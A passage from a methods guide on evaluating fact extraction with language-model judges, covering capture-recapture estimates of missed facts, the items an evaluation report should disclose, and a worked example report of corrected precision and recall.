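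Small counts add to the uncertainty. If 2 facts were on both lists instead of 3, the estimate would be 15. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that the standard formulas often give estimates that are too low. Adding up the counts from many documents helps. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that this loses no information when two inspectors look for defects.

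The method has worked in some similar cases. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes tests on the Wikidata knowledge base in which such estimates approached the true number of entities for 5 of 8 classes. When both judges are language models, it is safer to treat the result as a probable minimum. Replacing one of them with a person should make the lists more independent, and the person doesn't have to find everything.

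### What a report should state

Fiedler recommends that evaluations give the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, explain where the labels came from, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor. For an extraction, a report should state:

- the judge's exact model version, its prompt and the scope rules
- the raw counts E, W and M, and whether the scores pool or average them
- whether each score is raw or corrected, and by which method
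- how many facts people labelled, how the developer chose them, whether the labellers saw the verdicts, and how well they agreed
- a and r as counts, separately for each extractor in a comparison
- v and d, and how the developer measured d
- a confidence interval for each score, and which sources of uncertainty it includes

If nobody has measured d, the report should call recall uncorrected and say that it is probably too high. For the running example, a short statement could read:

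PPI++ gives an estimated precision of 0.875 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.90). Two people labelled 400 randomly chosen facts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 343 of the 350 correct facts and rejected 25 of the 50 wrong ones. It also graded 4,000 unlabelled facts.

Recall: 0.81 (0.75 to 0.85), corrected. Uncorrected: 0.90.
People confirmed 80 of 100 reported missing facts. The judge
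listed 20 of 50 planted facts that the extractor had missed.
The interval covers only the uncertainty in that last rate.
Planted facts may be easier to notice than real ones, so true
recall may be lower.
```
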